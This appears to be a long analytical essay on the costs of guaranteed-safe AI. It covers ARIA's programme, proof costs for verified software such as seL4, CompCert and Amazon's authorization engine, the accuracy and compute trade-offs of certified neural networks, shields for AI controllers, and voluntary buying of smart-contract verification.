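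ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand in 2025, shortly before applications for its second phase were due to close. In an interview that ARIA published on 28 November, Dalrymple recalled telling colleagues that he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. The agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping it immediately, and Dalrymple quickly agreed, as did the chief executive. Frontier models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected a dedicated team to add much less than he had once thought.

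A failed test was therefore not the reason ARIA cancelled the work on guaranteed-safe AI. But the cancellation ended the planned demonstration that such AI could compete, which might have helped persuade doubtful governments.

Rapid progress in AI has mixed effects on the game. If AI helps researchers finish their world models and proofs in five years instead of ten, the confidence each player needs falls from 57% to 40%. But progress also makes unrestricted AI more valuable. A safe system that doesn't improve as quickly will deliver a smaller fraction of that value, and a player who holds back will give up more each year.

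In May 2026, Ammann stopped treating an agreement between rivals as the programme's main route to safety, because she no longer thought it likely to come in time. The programme, which is due to finish at the end of 2027, now works on resilience. A country can adopt verified software for its own protection whatever its rivals decide, so this work does not depend on anyone reaching the 57% threshold.

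## How much verified software costs to build and run

ARIA's new plan relies on verified software. Engineers have been building such software for long enough to leave good records of its costs, whereas most figures in the debate about guaranteed-safe AI are estimates. Verifying software requires someone to produce a proof, may make the finished program slower, and may delay later changes until there is a new proof. These effects should be considered separately, because some projects spent heavily on labour but lost no speed.

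### seL4, an expensive proof of a fast kernel

The best-documented case is seL4, an operating-system kernel that researchers in Sydney finished proving correct in July 2009. A kernel is the part of an operating system with full control of the machine, so a single bug in it can do any amount of damage. seL4 is a microkernel, so it leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to separate programs. That kept it to about 8,500 lines of C code.

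*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports how much work it took to build and verify a microkernel. The team wrote a prototype in a language their proof software could read, rewrote it by hand in C for speed, and proved that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took 20.5 person-years, including 9 spent on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The total cost was $362 per line of code.

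Whether that is expensive depends on the comparison. Klein and colleagues expected a similar new kernel to take 8 person-years, including the proof, or $127 per line. Because a standard formula predicts 4 person-years for writing an ordinary kernel of this size, they concluded that verified software costs only about twice as much as conventional software. But writing seL4 itself, without the proof, took 2.2 person-years, and 8 is 3.6 times that. Gernot Heiser, one of the kernel's creators, prefers to compare seL4 with Pistachio, an unverified kernel from a similar university team. His blog post *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) puts Pistachio's cost at a half to a third of seL4's, not counting the reusable tools.

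seL4 was cheap compared with other high-assurance software. The industry's rule of thumb for the second-highest grade of security certification is $1,000 per line, and that grade doesn't require a proof about the code. Further proofs about seL4 also took less work than the original one. Showing that programs cannot alter data without permission took 7.4 person-months, which Klein and colleagues think is about a tenth of what it would have taken without the earlier proof. They could reason about the short specification and know that the result held for the C code too.

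The proof adds no overhead at run time, because the computer never executes it. But simplifying a program's design to make the proof easier could slow the program down. This used to happen. In the 1970s, a team at UCLA simplified a kernel so much that it ran about ten times slower, and the later Verisoft project accepted a hundredfold slowdown.

The seL4 team aimed to lose no more than 10% of performance. Programs on a microkernel constantly send each other messages, so the usual benchmark is the time one message takes. In 2009, the team measured 224 processor cycles, against 206 for a rival kernel with hand-written assembly code. The proof did not yet cover the fast path used to achieve this, and extending it took another five person-months. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Performance*, seL4 now beats every other microkernel by a factor of 2 to 10 on key benchmarks. The Foundation maintains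 the kernel, so it is not neutral, and it acknowledges that independent comparisons are scarce. The benchmark also measures only message passing, and a kernel this small might well be fast without a proof. Still, none of this evidence suggests that the proof made seL4 slow.

Changing the kernel is another matter. Klein and colleagues give these examples:

| Change to seL4 | Time to write it | Time to prove the kernel correct again |
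|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day | 2–3 days |
| A new call that combines several existing ones | A day | Less than a quarter of a person-month |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |

The number of lines a change affects is a poor predictor of how long it takes to prove. A new type of access right affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to prove, because it broke assumptions the team had relied on throughout the proof. But the team no longer has to fix programming errors in the verified code. Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the C code before most of the proof work began, and the team found another 144 during the proof.

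Large features can wait years for a proof. In 2018, the seL4 team published a scheduling design that lets safety-critical and less critical tasks share a processor, which car makers need. Customers could use it, but it had no proof. In March 2026, Heiser still expected the proof in 2027 (*seL4*, 2026), and the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* had scheduled it for the third quarter of that year. Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the original verification, finished it about a year early for one family of processors (*seL4 News*, seL4 Foundation, 2026). It still has to adapt the proof to 64-bit Arm chips.

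Other gaps remain. When Heiser wrote, the proofs held only if the kernel ran on a single processor core, although most modern chips have several. No verified version covers the code that starts the machine up, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*. The Foundation's release 17.0.0 fixed security problems, some of which Anthropic had reported, in unverified versions and in code outside the scope of the proofs. A customer who wants the newest features or a second core must therefore either wait or do without the guarantee.

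Heiser also warns that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's length, so a specification ten times as long would take a hundred times the work. Splitting the program into ten independent modules would in theory reduce that to only ten times the work, but the parts of a kernel depend on each other too much for this to help seL4.

### CompCert, where proof did cost some speed

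CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. It comes with a proof that the instructions do what the original C program prescribes. Xavier Leroy, its main author, described it in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009). CompCert then consisted of 42,000 lines written for the proof assistant Coq and had taken about three person-years. The compiler itself made up 14% of the lines and the proof 76%. The rest defined the languages involved.

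By those figures, CompCert took 0.5 person-years of programming and proof per thousand lines, for a compiler proper of about 5,900 lines. seL4 took 2.2 person-years of programming and 11 of kernel-specific proof for 8,500 lines, or about 1.6 per thousand. The kernel therefore took roughly three times as much work per line, although a line of CompCert's Coq usually does more than a line of seL4's C. A likely reason for the difference is that the parts of a kernel keep changing the same memory, whereas a compiler turns one file into another.

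Leroy found that programs compiled with CompCert ran 7% slower on average than those compiled with GCC, the compiler behind most Linux software, at GCC's first level of optimisation, and 12% slower at its second. GCC has more ways of speeding up code, and in CompCert somebody has to prove that each one is safe.

In return, customers get a compiler with far fewer errors. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) ran randomly generated programs through several compilers and looked for differences in the results. They reported 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM. They also found errors in CompCert, but only in parts the proof didn't cover. After its developers fixed these, testing that used about six years of processor time found no further case of CompCert producing wrong code.

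The seL4 team kept GCC's speed without having to trust GCC. They compiled the kernel with it and then used automated tools to prove that the machine code matched the C code. This took about two person-years.

### Verified cryptography in browsers

Browsers encrypt traffic with short arithmetic routines that run constantly, so developers would soon replace a slow version. Some of this code is now formally verified.

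Fiat-Crypto, from MIT, is a program that generates code for cryptographic arithmetic. Its developers proved the generator correct, so the proof covers whatever code it produces. *Simple High-Level Code for Cryptographic Arithmetic* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2019) reported that the output matched the fastest known C code, though hand-tuned assembly could still be faster. Google adopted it in the cryptographic library that Chrome uses. Supporting another encryption standard of the same kind needs hardly any new proof, so this is one of the clearest cases where developers can spread the cost of a proof over many products.

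With HACL*, by contrast, programmers write each algorithm in F*, a language designed for proofs, and a tool translates it into C. Mozilla put the HACL* version of one widely used algorithm into Firefox in 2017 and found it almost 20% faster on 64-bit machines than the code it replaced. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys et al.) reports that EverCrypt, a library that builds on HACL*, runs in both Firefox and the Linux kernel.

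Engineers can also prove existing code correct without rewriting it. *Formally verifying industry cryptography* (2022) describes how specialists at the company Galois did this for two algorithms in an Amazon library. The work took about nine person-months. According to the article, verifying thousands of lines of highly optimised code typically takes months.

### Amazon's authorization engine, before and after

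Amazon's project comes closest to a fair comparison, because a verified program replaced an unverified one that did the same job. The program is the authorization engine of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. It checks more than a billion requests a second against customers' access rules and allows or refuses each one. By 2019, the old engine had become so important that engineers hesitated to change it.

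The new engine took four years, and the paper about it has 38 authors. Chakarov and colleagues wrote the engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and translated it into Java. The proofs took less than a third of the effort, which they divide evenly between three jobs: writing the specification, program and proofs; building a translator that produced readable Java; and testing.

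Verifying 2,751 lines of program in Dafny took 11,570 lines of specification and proof, a ratio of about 4 to 1. For seL4 the ratio was about 24 to 1. Much of the difference is probably because Dafny passes routine proof steps to automatic solvers, which the seL4 team largely did without.

Amazon launched the engine in early 2024. The average time to answer a request fell by 65%, making the new engine almost three times as fast. On four busy services, the 99th-percentile response time, which only the slowest 1% of requests exceed, fell by 83%. AWS's blog post *An unexpected discovery* calls the engine only "50% faster", so the exact gain depends on which measurement one accepts.

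Some of this improvement would have come from any careful rewrite of a program more than ten years old. But the proofs helped by letting engineers try aggressive optimisations and find out straight away whether they had broken anything. Chakarov and colleagues say that no optimisation made during the final trials changed an answer.

In those trials, the team ran the new engine alongside the old one on live requests for a year and compared the results. They found seven kinds of mismatch that the proofs could not catch, because each came from an error or omission in the specification. In one, the team had decided to ignore milliseconds in dates, which occasionally changed whether a request was allowed. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests.

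Amazon's experience with delay is the opposite of seL4's. Engineers on its S3 storage service used to update the index, which keeps track of where data is, three or four times a year because each change needed extensive testing. With formal methods, they update it every one to two months. AWS is promoting its own techniques here, but the explanation is plausible because its engineers mostly make contained changes, which also took little effort to prove in seL4, and the alternative was months of review. The long delay came before the launch, while the team built the first specification and proof.

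### What AI has done to the price

In all these projects, the main expense was skilled people's time. AI has greatly reduced that expense, but it has also reduced the cost of writing ordinary code. Ammann cites Claude Opus 4.6 rewriting a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Proof by hand cannot keep up with that pace, since at seL4's rate of 1.3 person-years of proof per thousand lines, verifying that much code would take about 21 person-years.

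AI can write the proofs as well. In "vericoding", a person supplies a formal specification, and an AI system writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested ordinary language models on 12,504 specifications in three languages:

| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
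| Rust, with the Verus verifier | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

The table doesn't rank the languages fairly, because they were tested on different problems and automate different amounts of the work. In Lean, the AI usually has to spell out steps that Dafny's solvers would fill in. Adding an English description of the task made no significant difference. The success rate on an easier task, where the program already exists and the AI only has to prove it correct, rose from 68% to 96% in Dafny within a year.

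These rates date from September 2025, and models have improved so much since then that the rates are best read as a minimum for late 2026. They also come from self-contained problems, whereas much of seL4's cost came from repairing proofs in a large existing project. Researchers have begun to test this kind of work separately. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses both the vericoding problems and Dalek Bench, in which an AI has to complete or repair Lean proofs that depend on definitions in the surrounding codebase.

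The largest machine-written proofs so far are in mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). In October, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, needed 24 days, or more than 600 pages of the human proof a day. Before such AI existed, a team led by the mathematician Georges Gonthier spent six years formalizing one 255-page part of the same classification, finishing in 2012.

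For Fermat, the human labour came to about half a person-month. Computing is an additional cost, which could be large with dozens of agents running for days. But at the rates behind Klein and colleagues' figures, the kernel-specific part of the seL4 proof cost about $1.5 million in labour, so spending several hundred thousand dollars on computing for a proof of that size would still save money.

Mathematics is an easier test for AI than software verification in one respect. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and will never change, so people can easily check that the AI has proved the right statement. A software specification can run to thousands of lines, and it changes as customers ask for new features.

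Work on verifying ordinary software is under way. In November 2025, Tegmark said that his group was verifying the messaging app Signal. Martin Dehnel-Wild, chief scientist of a company that sells an seL4-based operating system, planned to demonstrate what AI can do with formal tools at the September 2026 seL4 conference. He said AI was "rapidly lowering the barrier to entry" for these tools. In his abstract, published in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), he blames the remaining obstacles mostly on the field itself, citing problems such as awkward tools and too little support for customers whose systems keep changing.

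### Why the prices do not carry over to open-ended tasks

Verified software has succeeded where people could say exactly what the program should do. Dodds, Launchbury and Magill explain in *Formal Methods at Scale* that cryptography suits proof so well because published standards define each algorithm, the code is short, its connections to other code are clear, and it rarely changes. CompCert's developers could work from the definition of the C language. Amazon's engineers had an engine whose behaviour customers already relied on, but they still needed a year of live comparisons to get the specification right.

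An AI system that gives advice or does research has no such standard, and there is no older system whose answers everyone accepts as correct. A cost per line of code therefore can't be applied to these tasks.

Even for tasks with a specification, the good results on speed may not carry over. The seL4 team has to prove each version of the kernel correct only once, and that proof covers every message the version will ever pass. Dalrymple's gatekeeper needs a new certificate for each decision, so proof again adds work while the system runs. A grid operator could avoid this by having AI write an ordinary dispatch program and proving that program correct once, as Tegmark recommends. The costs of seL4 or Amazon's engine would then be a reasonable guide to the cost of the software, but they would be little help in estimating the cost of the world model. seL4's proof assumes that the processor works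 as its manual describes, and no comparable description exists of how a million households use electricity in a heatwave.

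## How much performance certified neural networks give up

Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI will turn what neural networks have learned into ordinary code, which engineers could then verify as they verified seL4. Until that works for tasks like recognising images, a guarantee about a learned system has to cover the neural network itself. Researchers have spent about ten years on such guarantees, mostly for image classifiers. Their results measure one part of the alignment tax, which is how much worse a system becomes at a task it can already do.

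An attacker can usually change the label a network gives a photograph by altering the image too slightly for a person to notice. A certificate proves that no change up to a stated size will alter the network's answer for one particular photograph, but it doesn't prove that the answer is right. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, report a classifier that had certificates for 70% of its test images, but only 56% of the images were both certified and correctly labelled, so one in five certified answers was wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images with both a correct label and a certificate.

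Researchers measure the size of a change to an image in two ways. A per-pixel limit of 2/255 lets each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, move by at most 2. A combined limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a combined change of 1 could move one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Results under the two kinds of limit aren't comparable.

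### Pushing a range of inputs through the network

Bound propagation starts by replacing each colour value with a range that covers every value an attacker could give it. It then calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each unit could produce. Suppose one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, another between 0.1 and 0.3, and a unit computes twice the first minus the second. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The last layer produces a range of scores for each label. If the lowest possible score for "cat" is above the highest possible score for every other label, no permitted change can stop the network from answering "cat".

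The ranges always contain the true values but are often too wide. Suppose two units both copy an input between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always zero, but simple interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up over many layers, until the ranges for the "cat" and "dog" scores overlap even if no attack could succeed.

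Developers therefore train the network to keep its ranges narrow. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, combine two training goals:

loss = (1 − α) × (error on attacked images) + α × (worst error the ranges allow)

The first term makes the network resist the attacks used in training. Melis and colleagues do this by having it imitate a "teacher", a network of the same design trained only on attacked images. The second term makes the network's robustness provable. On one test, they tried values of α between 0.0005 and 0.05. Lowering α raised ordinary accuracy, and at first it raised certified accuracy too, but below a certain point certified accuracy collapsed.

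After training, a slower and more exact verifier checks each image. Most units in these networks pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. If a unit's input range includes both positive and negative numbers, the verifier can split the problem into two cases and bound each separately. Thirty such units could produce about a billion cases, so the method has worked mainly on small networks trained to be easy to verify.

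### Taking a vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It adds random noise to many copies of the photograph, runs each through the network and returns the most common label. A small change by the attacker shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the labels. If the most common label is far enough ahead, the change can't alter the result.

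Cohen and colleagues proved exactly how large a change the vote can withstand. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning label gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B, then the answer is the same for every combined change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 99% to 1% (p_A = 0.99, p_B = 0.01), the radius R is about 1.16. If the vote is 80% to 20%, R falls to 0.42. More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote but makes the photographs harder to recognise. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 kinds of object, raising σ from 0.25 to 1 cut ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%.

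Nobody can compute the exact vote shares for a large network, so the certificate relies on a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that the stated radius was too large. Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius, about 2.5σ with 1,000 copies and 3.8σ with 100,000. By the same formula, cutting the chance of a false certificate to one in a million would have a much smaller effect, reducing the 3.8σ to about 3.6σ.

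A third method builds the network so that its output can't change quickly as the input changes. Suppose a small change to the input can change the output by at most K times as much, where K is called the Lipschitz constant. If the winning label leads by a margin m, no input change smaller than m/K can alter the answer. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid K for the whole network, but usually one far larger than necessary. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids most of this overestimate by using layers that preserve distances, which made it possible to train networks with up to two billion weights.

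### The accuracy that certified networks lose

The fairest comparison is between networks of the same design, so the table compares networks trained only to resist attacks with networks trained to be certifiable as well. "Under attack" means the share of images the network still labelled correctly after a standard set of attacks. The first three rows come from Melis and colleagues, and the last comes from De Palma's *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

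| Test and per-pixel limit | Attack-trained: ordinary accuracy | Attack-trained: under attack | Certified: ordinary accuracy | Certified: under attack | Certified: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% | 33.2% | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |
| ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, 1/255 | 40.3% | 25.3% | 28.6% | 18.4% | 14.1% |

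Certification lowers accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points on unaltered images but by only 2 to 7 points under attack. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the certified network misclassifies 21 of every 100 unaltered images instead of 11.

In return, the owner of a certified network knows its robust accuracy much more precisely. The true figure is at least the share of images with correct answers that are proved stable, and at most the share with correct answers that withstand attack. For the certified network in the first row, these bounds are about three points apart. For the attack-trained network, the true figure could be anywhere from close to zero to 72.4%, because the verifier failed to prove the answer stable for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

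These are small networks, and a buyer would compare a certified product with the best on offer. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) puts the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 99.5%. Its strongest attack-tested network, from 2024, scores 93.6% on ordinary images and 75.3% under attacks of up to 8/255. For attacks of that size, the best certified network that Melis and colleagues list, a special design called SortNet, has 54.8% ordinary accuracy and 40.4% guaranteed accuracy. A buyer who insisted on proof would therefore give up about 39 points of ordinary accuracy compared with the attack-tested network. The guaranteed accuracy is also lower than the attack-tested network's score under the best attacks that researchers commonly use. Choosing the certified network only makes sense for a buyer who expects attackers to find better attacks, as they have against many earlier defences.

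Some of the accuracy loss comes from training a network to resist attacks, even without certification. Bunzel compared 184 networks trained this way with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found that they lost 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points of accuracy on average, depending on the test. About half of the matches were approximate, but the exact ones gave a similar range of 4 to 14 points. He complains that papers on robustness rarely report this comparison, so a company can't tell whether a network with 84% accuracy has lost 2 points or 10.

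The results are much better under combined limits, at least for smoothing. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) first clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use. An existing classifier then labels the cleaned copies. The cleaning introduces its own errors, so the researchers train the classifier on the worst of them. The table compares their ImageNet results with those of Cohen and colleagues and with those of the distance-preserving networks.

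| Method on ImageNet | Combined limit | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues, 2019) | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing with denoising (Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025) | 0.5 | 79% | 74% |
| | 1.0 | 79% | 64% |
| Distance-preserving network (Hu and colleagues, 2026) | 0.14 | 57% | 41% |
| | 1.0 | 41% | 22% |

In six years, certified accuracy at a limit of 0.5 rose from 49% to 74%. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the 74% has a margin of error of about nine points, but the improvement is too large to be explained by sampling error. Ordinary accuracy is 79%, which is 12 points below the best uncertified figure Bunzel gives for ImageNet. The distance-preserving networks are faster but much less accurate, even though the one in the table has far more weights than the classifier and denoiser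 combined.

### The extra computation for each answer

An uncertified network needs one pass to label an image. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of the field, a classifier with a known Lipschitz constant also needs only one pass to both label an image and certify the result. Smoothing needs thousands of passes. Zargarbashi and colleagues use 2,000 per image, an increase of 199,900% by Leike's measure of extra computing per use. Smoothing took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a single graphics card of the time. Exact verification can take even longer, and De Palma allowed up to 600 seconds per image.

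A grid operator who makes a decision every five minutes could wait 110 seconds, but a driver couldn't. *RRISE* (2026), which proposes a faster substitute, also describes the delay as a problem for any application that needs a quick reply. The noisy copies don't depend on each other, so an operator could run them on many chips at once, which would shorten the delay but not lower the cost of the computation.

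The vote takes much less computing time without the certificate. Cohen and colleagues got a prediction in 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, though the method declined to answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it declined for 1%.

Several groups are trying to reduce the number of passes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation and cuts the computation per certificate nearly tenfold. Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the passes further by weakening the guarantee. They use a sample of typical images to tune a one-pass test that predicts which answers are stable. With the 50 passes still needed to choose the label, this takes 51 passes instead of 2,000 and approves 56% of images instead of 70%. If the full method then checks the images this test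 rejects, the approved share rises to 72%, but the average rises to 829 passes.

The low-compute test no longer guarantees any particular answer. In these experiments, it guaranteed only that, on average, an attacker could flip the label and still get approval for at most 5% of images. That might be enough for sorting holiday photographs, but a dispatch system with a limit of one in a million would need a far stricter setting. The developer would then need more than a million typical examples just to tune the test, by the formula Zargarbashi and colleagues use. Nobody is likely to have that many examples of rare and dangerous situations.

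There are two ways to get a certificate at present. Distance-preserving networks provide one with almost no extra computation but get many more answers wrong, while smoothing keeps most of the accuracy but multiplies the computation needed for every answer.

### Is the loss inherent?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued that the loss in accuracy follows from the mathematics of the task. If they're right, better research can't remove it. They imagined data with one strong feature, which matches the correct label 95% of the time, and many weak ones, each barely better than chance. An ordinary classifier can average the weak features and be right almost always. But an attacker who can shift every feature a little can make the weak ones point to the wrong label. A classifier that resists this attack has to rely on the strong feature, so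 it can't do better than 95%.

The trade-off in this model is provably steep. If the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with ordinary accuracy 1 − δ has an accuracy under attack of at most δp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary data is right at most 19% of the time under attack.

Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that real photographs aren't like this. They measured how far apart images with different labels are in common test sets. In CIFAR-10, the closest such pair in the training data differs by about 54 of the 255 levels in at least one colour value. An attacker who can change each value by only 8 levels can't make one of these images look like the other, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist for such data. They blamed training methods, which either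 failed to make networks smooth enough or produced networks that did badly on new images.

Both arguments are sound, but they assume different kinds of data. For standard photographs and small changes, the measurements support Yang and colleagues. But even if a good classifier exists, it may not be possible to find it with a limited number of training images. The measurements are also weak evidence about other kinds of data. In fraud detection or medicine, for example, the useful evidence may consist of many faint signals.

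Neither argument explains the extra loss from certification. The two networks in each row of the first table face the same images and the same attacks, and the attack-trained one does better on both counts. What the certified network gains is that a verifier can follow it. Its lower accuracy is the price of being provable with today's tools, and several results suggest that better tools would lower that price:

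- At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, SortNet's unusual design has a certified accuracy 4.6 points above that of the best conventional network. De Palma suspects that conventional networks have fundamental limits at this size of change.
- Training with looser ranges works better than training with tighter ones, even though tighter ranges describe the network more accurately. The usual explanation is that tight ranges make the training goal jump about, which is a problem with the optimisation and not with the task.
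- Hu and colleagues tested networks of different widths on 400 ImageNet classes, with a combined limit of 1. Making the network four times as wide raised ordinary accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%.

The last result is the most encouraging for guaranteed-safe AI, because unrestricted AI has improved by getting larger. But doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers left certified accuracy almost unchanged. On the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, a larger network had lower certified accuracy at the bigger limits until Hu and colleagues added artificial training images. Uncertified networks also improve with size, so scaling up may not narrow the gap.

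### Controllers and shields

An AI that takes actions, such as Dalrymple's dispatch AI, doesn't have to be provably safe itself if it has a shield, a program that replaces any action it can't show to be safe. Dalrymple's gatekeeper with its backup controller is one example. With a shield, the learned controller can be as large and opaque as its developers like, and it loses performance only when the shield replaces an action.

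How much performance a shielded system loses depends on how often the shield overrides the learned controller. Suppose a learned dispatcher saves 10% of a grid's fuel and the backup saves 2% (invented figures). If the shield overrides 5% of decisions, and all decisions matter equally, the combined system saves 9.6%. If the shield overrides 40% because its model is overly conservative, the saving falls to 6.8%. As with image classifiers, loose bounds reduce performance, because the shield rejects safe actions along with dangerous ones.

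A shield can also improve a system's overall performance. If the unshielded dispatcher had a 5% chance each year of causing a blackout that cost as much as a year's fuel, its average net saving would be 5%, which is less than it would save with even the cautious shield.

Bound propagation can also help verify the learned certificates that Ammann favours. To prove that an energy-like quantity falls from every state in some region, a verifier can divide the region into boxes and bound the change in each one. This happens before deployment, so the proof doesn't slow down decisions. But the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of variables. With ten slices per variable, three variables need a thousand boxes and twelve need a trillion. Better verifiers cut finely only where they have to, yet the work still grows exponentially in the worst case, and a power grid has thousands of variables.

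### Why so little of this reaches language models

Language models rely on attention, a mechanism that lets each part of a text draw on every other part. *Lipschitz Thinking* states that standard network layers have a Lipschitz constant, except for attention layers. Hu and colleagues left attention out of their design for this reason and instead mixed information by shifting it between neighbouring parts of the image. Nobody knows whether a language model built that way could compete with current ones.

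Smoothing avoids the problem because it uses only the network's outputs. For text, the noise and the attacker's changes can be added or deleted tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads. Zargarbashi and colleagues present their test, which takes less computation, partly as a way to make such certificates practical for language models.

Smoothing takes the most common answer across many noisy copies of a request, so it only works if answers repeat. They do when a filter judges whether a request is harmful, since there are only two answers, but a model that writes a letter from each copy will hardly ever write the same one twice. The method therefore suits filters much better than the models they protect. Even a certified filter guarantees only that its verdict will stay the same if a few tokens are added or deleted. Rewording the whole request changes far more than that, and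 the original verdict may have been wrong anyway.

Compute matters here too, because a company would have to run the filter on every request. If one pass of the filter takes 1% as much compute as the answer it guards, 2,000 passes take 20 times as much as the answer. The 51-pass version would add only about 51%, but its guarantee covers the average request, not each individual request.

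## Whether buyers pay for verified systems without being forced

Certified neural networks are less accurate or use far more computing power, so a company will deploy them only if somebody values the certificate more than the lost accuracy or extra computing power. Dalrymple and Ammann expect such customers to exist. The fairest test is what people have bought when no law required it. Aviation, rail and smart cards provide little evidence because certification is compulsory there.

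### Blockchain contracts

The clearest voluntary market is for proofs about smart contracts that hold money on a blockchain. Anyone can read the code and look for a way to steal the money. Certora, a company that sells such proofs, says in a presentation that stolen money can't be recovered and that customers will pay six figures or more.

Aave, a lending service whose token holders vote on its spending, is a long-standing customer. It moved from one-off projects to continuous proof work in March 2022, after Certora's proposal, *Continuous Formal Verification* (2022), won 99.67% of the vote. The proposal cited a bug in an upgrade at Compound, another lending service, that had recently caused huge losses. Three and a half years later, Certora offered a year's work on Aave's new version, V4 (Certora, 2025), and separate work on the older code (Certora, 2025). The token holders backed both.

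| Contract | Price | What Aave paid for |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | $1.7 million for six months | Continuous proof work and a new bug-finding tool |
| October 2025, V4 | $2.39 million for a year | One proof engineer, two security reviewers, and 1.5 people for monitoring and randomised testing |
| October 2025, older code | $238,000 for a year | Reviews of governance proposals, and help in emergencies |

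Proof is a fairly small part of the V4 contract. One proof engineer costs about $530,000 after Certora's 32% discount, or 22% of the total. Certora's list price is $780,000 a year for either a proof engineer or an ordinary security reviewer, so Aave pays no premium for proof. The contract for older code leaves out routine code review because nobody expects to upgrade that code again.

Aave also set aside $1.5 million for other checks on V4, including audits by several firms and a six-week public contest with more than 900 participants. Aave Labs' *Aave V4 Security by Design* reports that each method found things the others had missed. The developers evidently value proof, but they don't trust it enough to drop the other checks.

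Buyers have good reason not to, because a system with proven properties can still be hacked. In 2022, Certora proved that users' shares in a pool at Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange, could never add up to more than the total supply of shares, and that nobody could create new shares without adding assets. On 3 November 2025, attackers took more than $100 million from Balancer across nine blockchain networks, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025).

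Balancer's code rounded an amount down where it should have rounded up. An error of up to one unit hardly matters in a pool of a million units, but it could be 10% of a pool of ten, so the attackers nearly emptied the pools before exploiting it. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains that the proved properties were too weak to rule this out. A stronger property, that swapping one token for another and back never leaves the trader with more than before, would have caught the bug. Specialists had not thought to include this simple rule, even though their field has unusually clear specifications.

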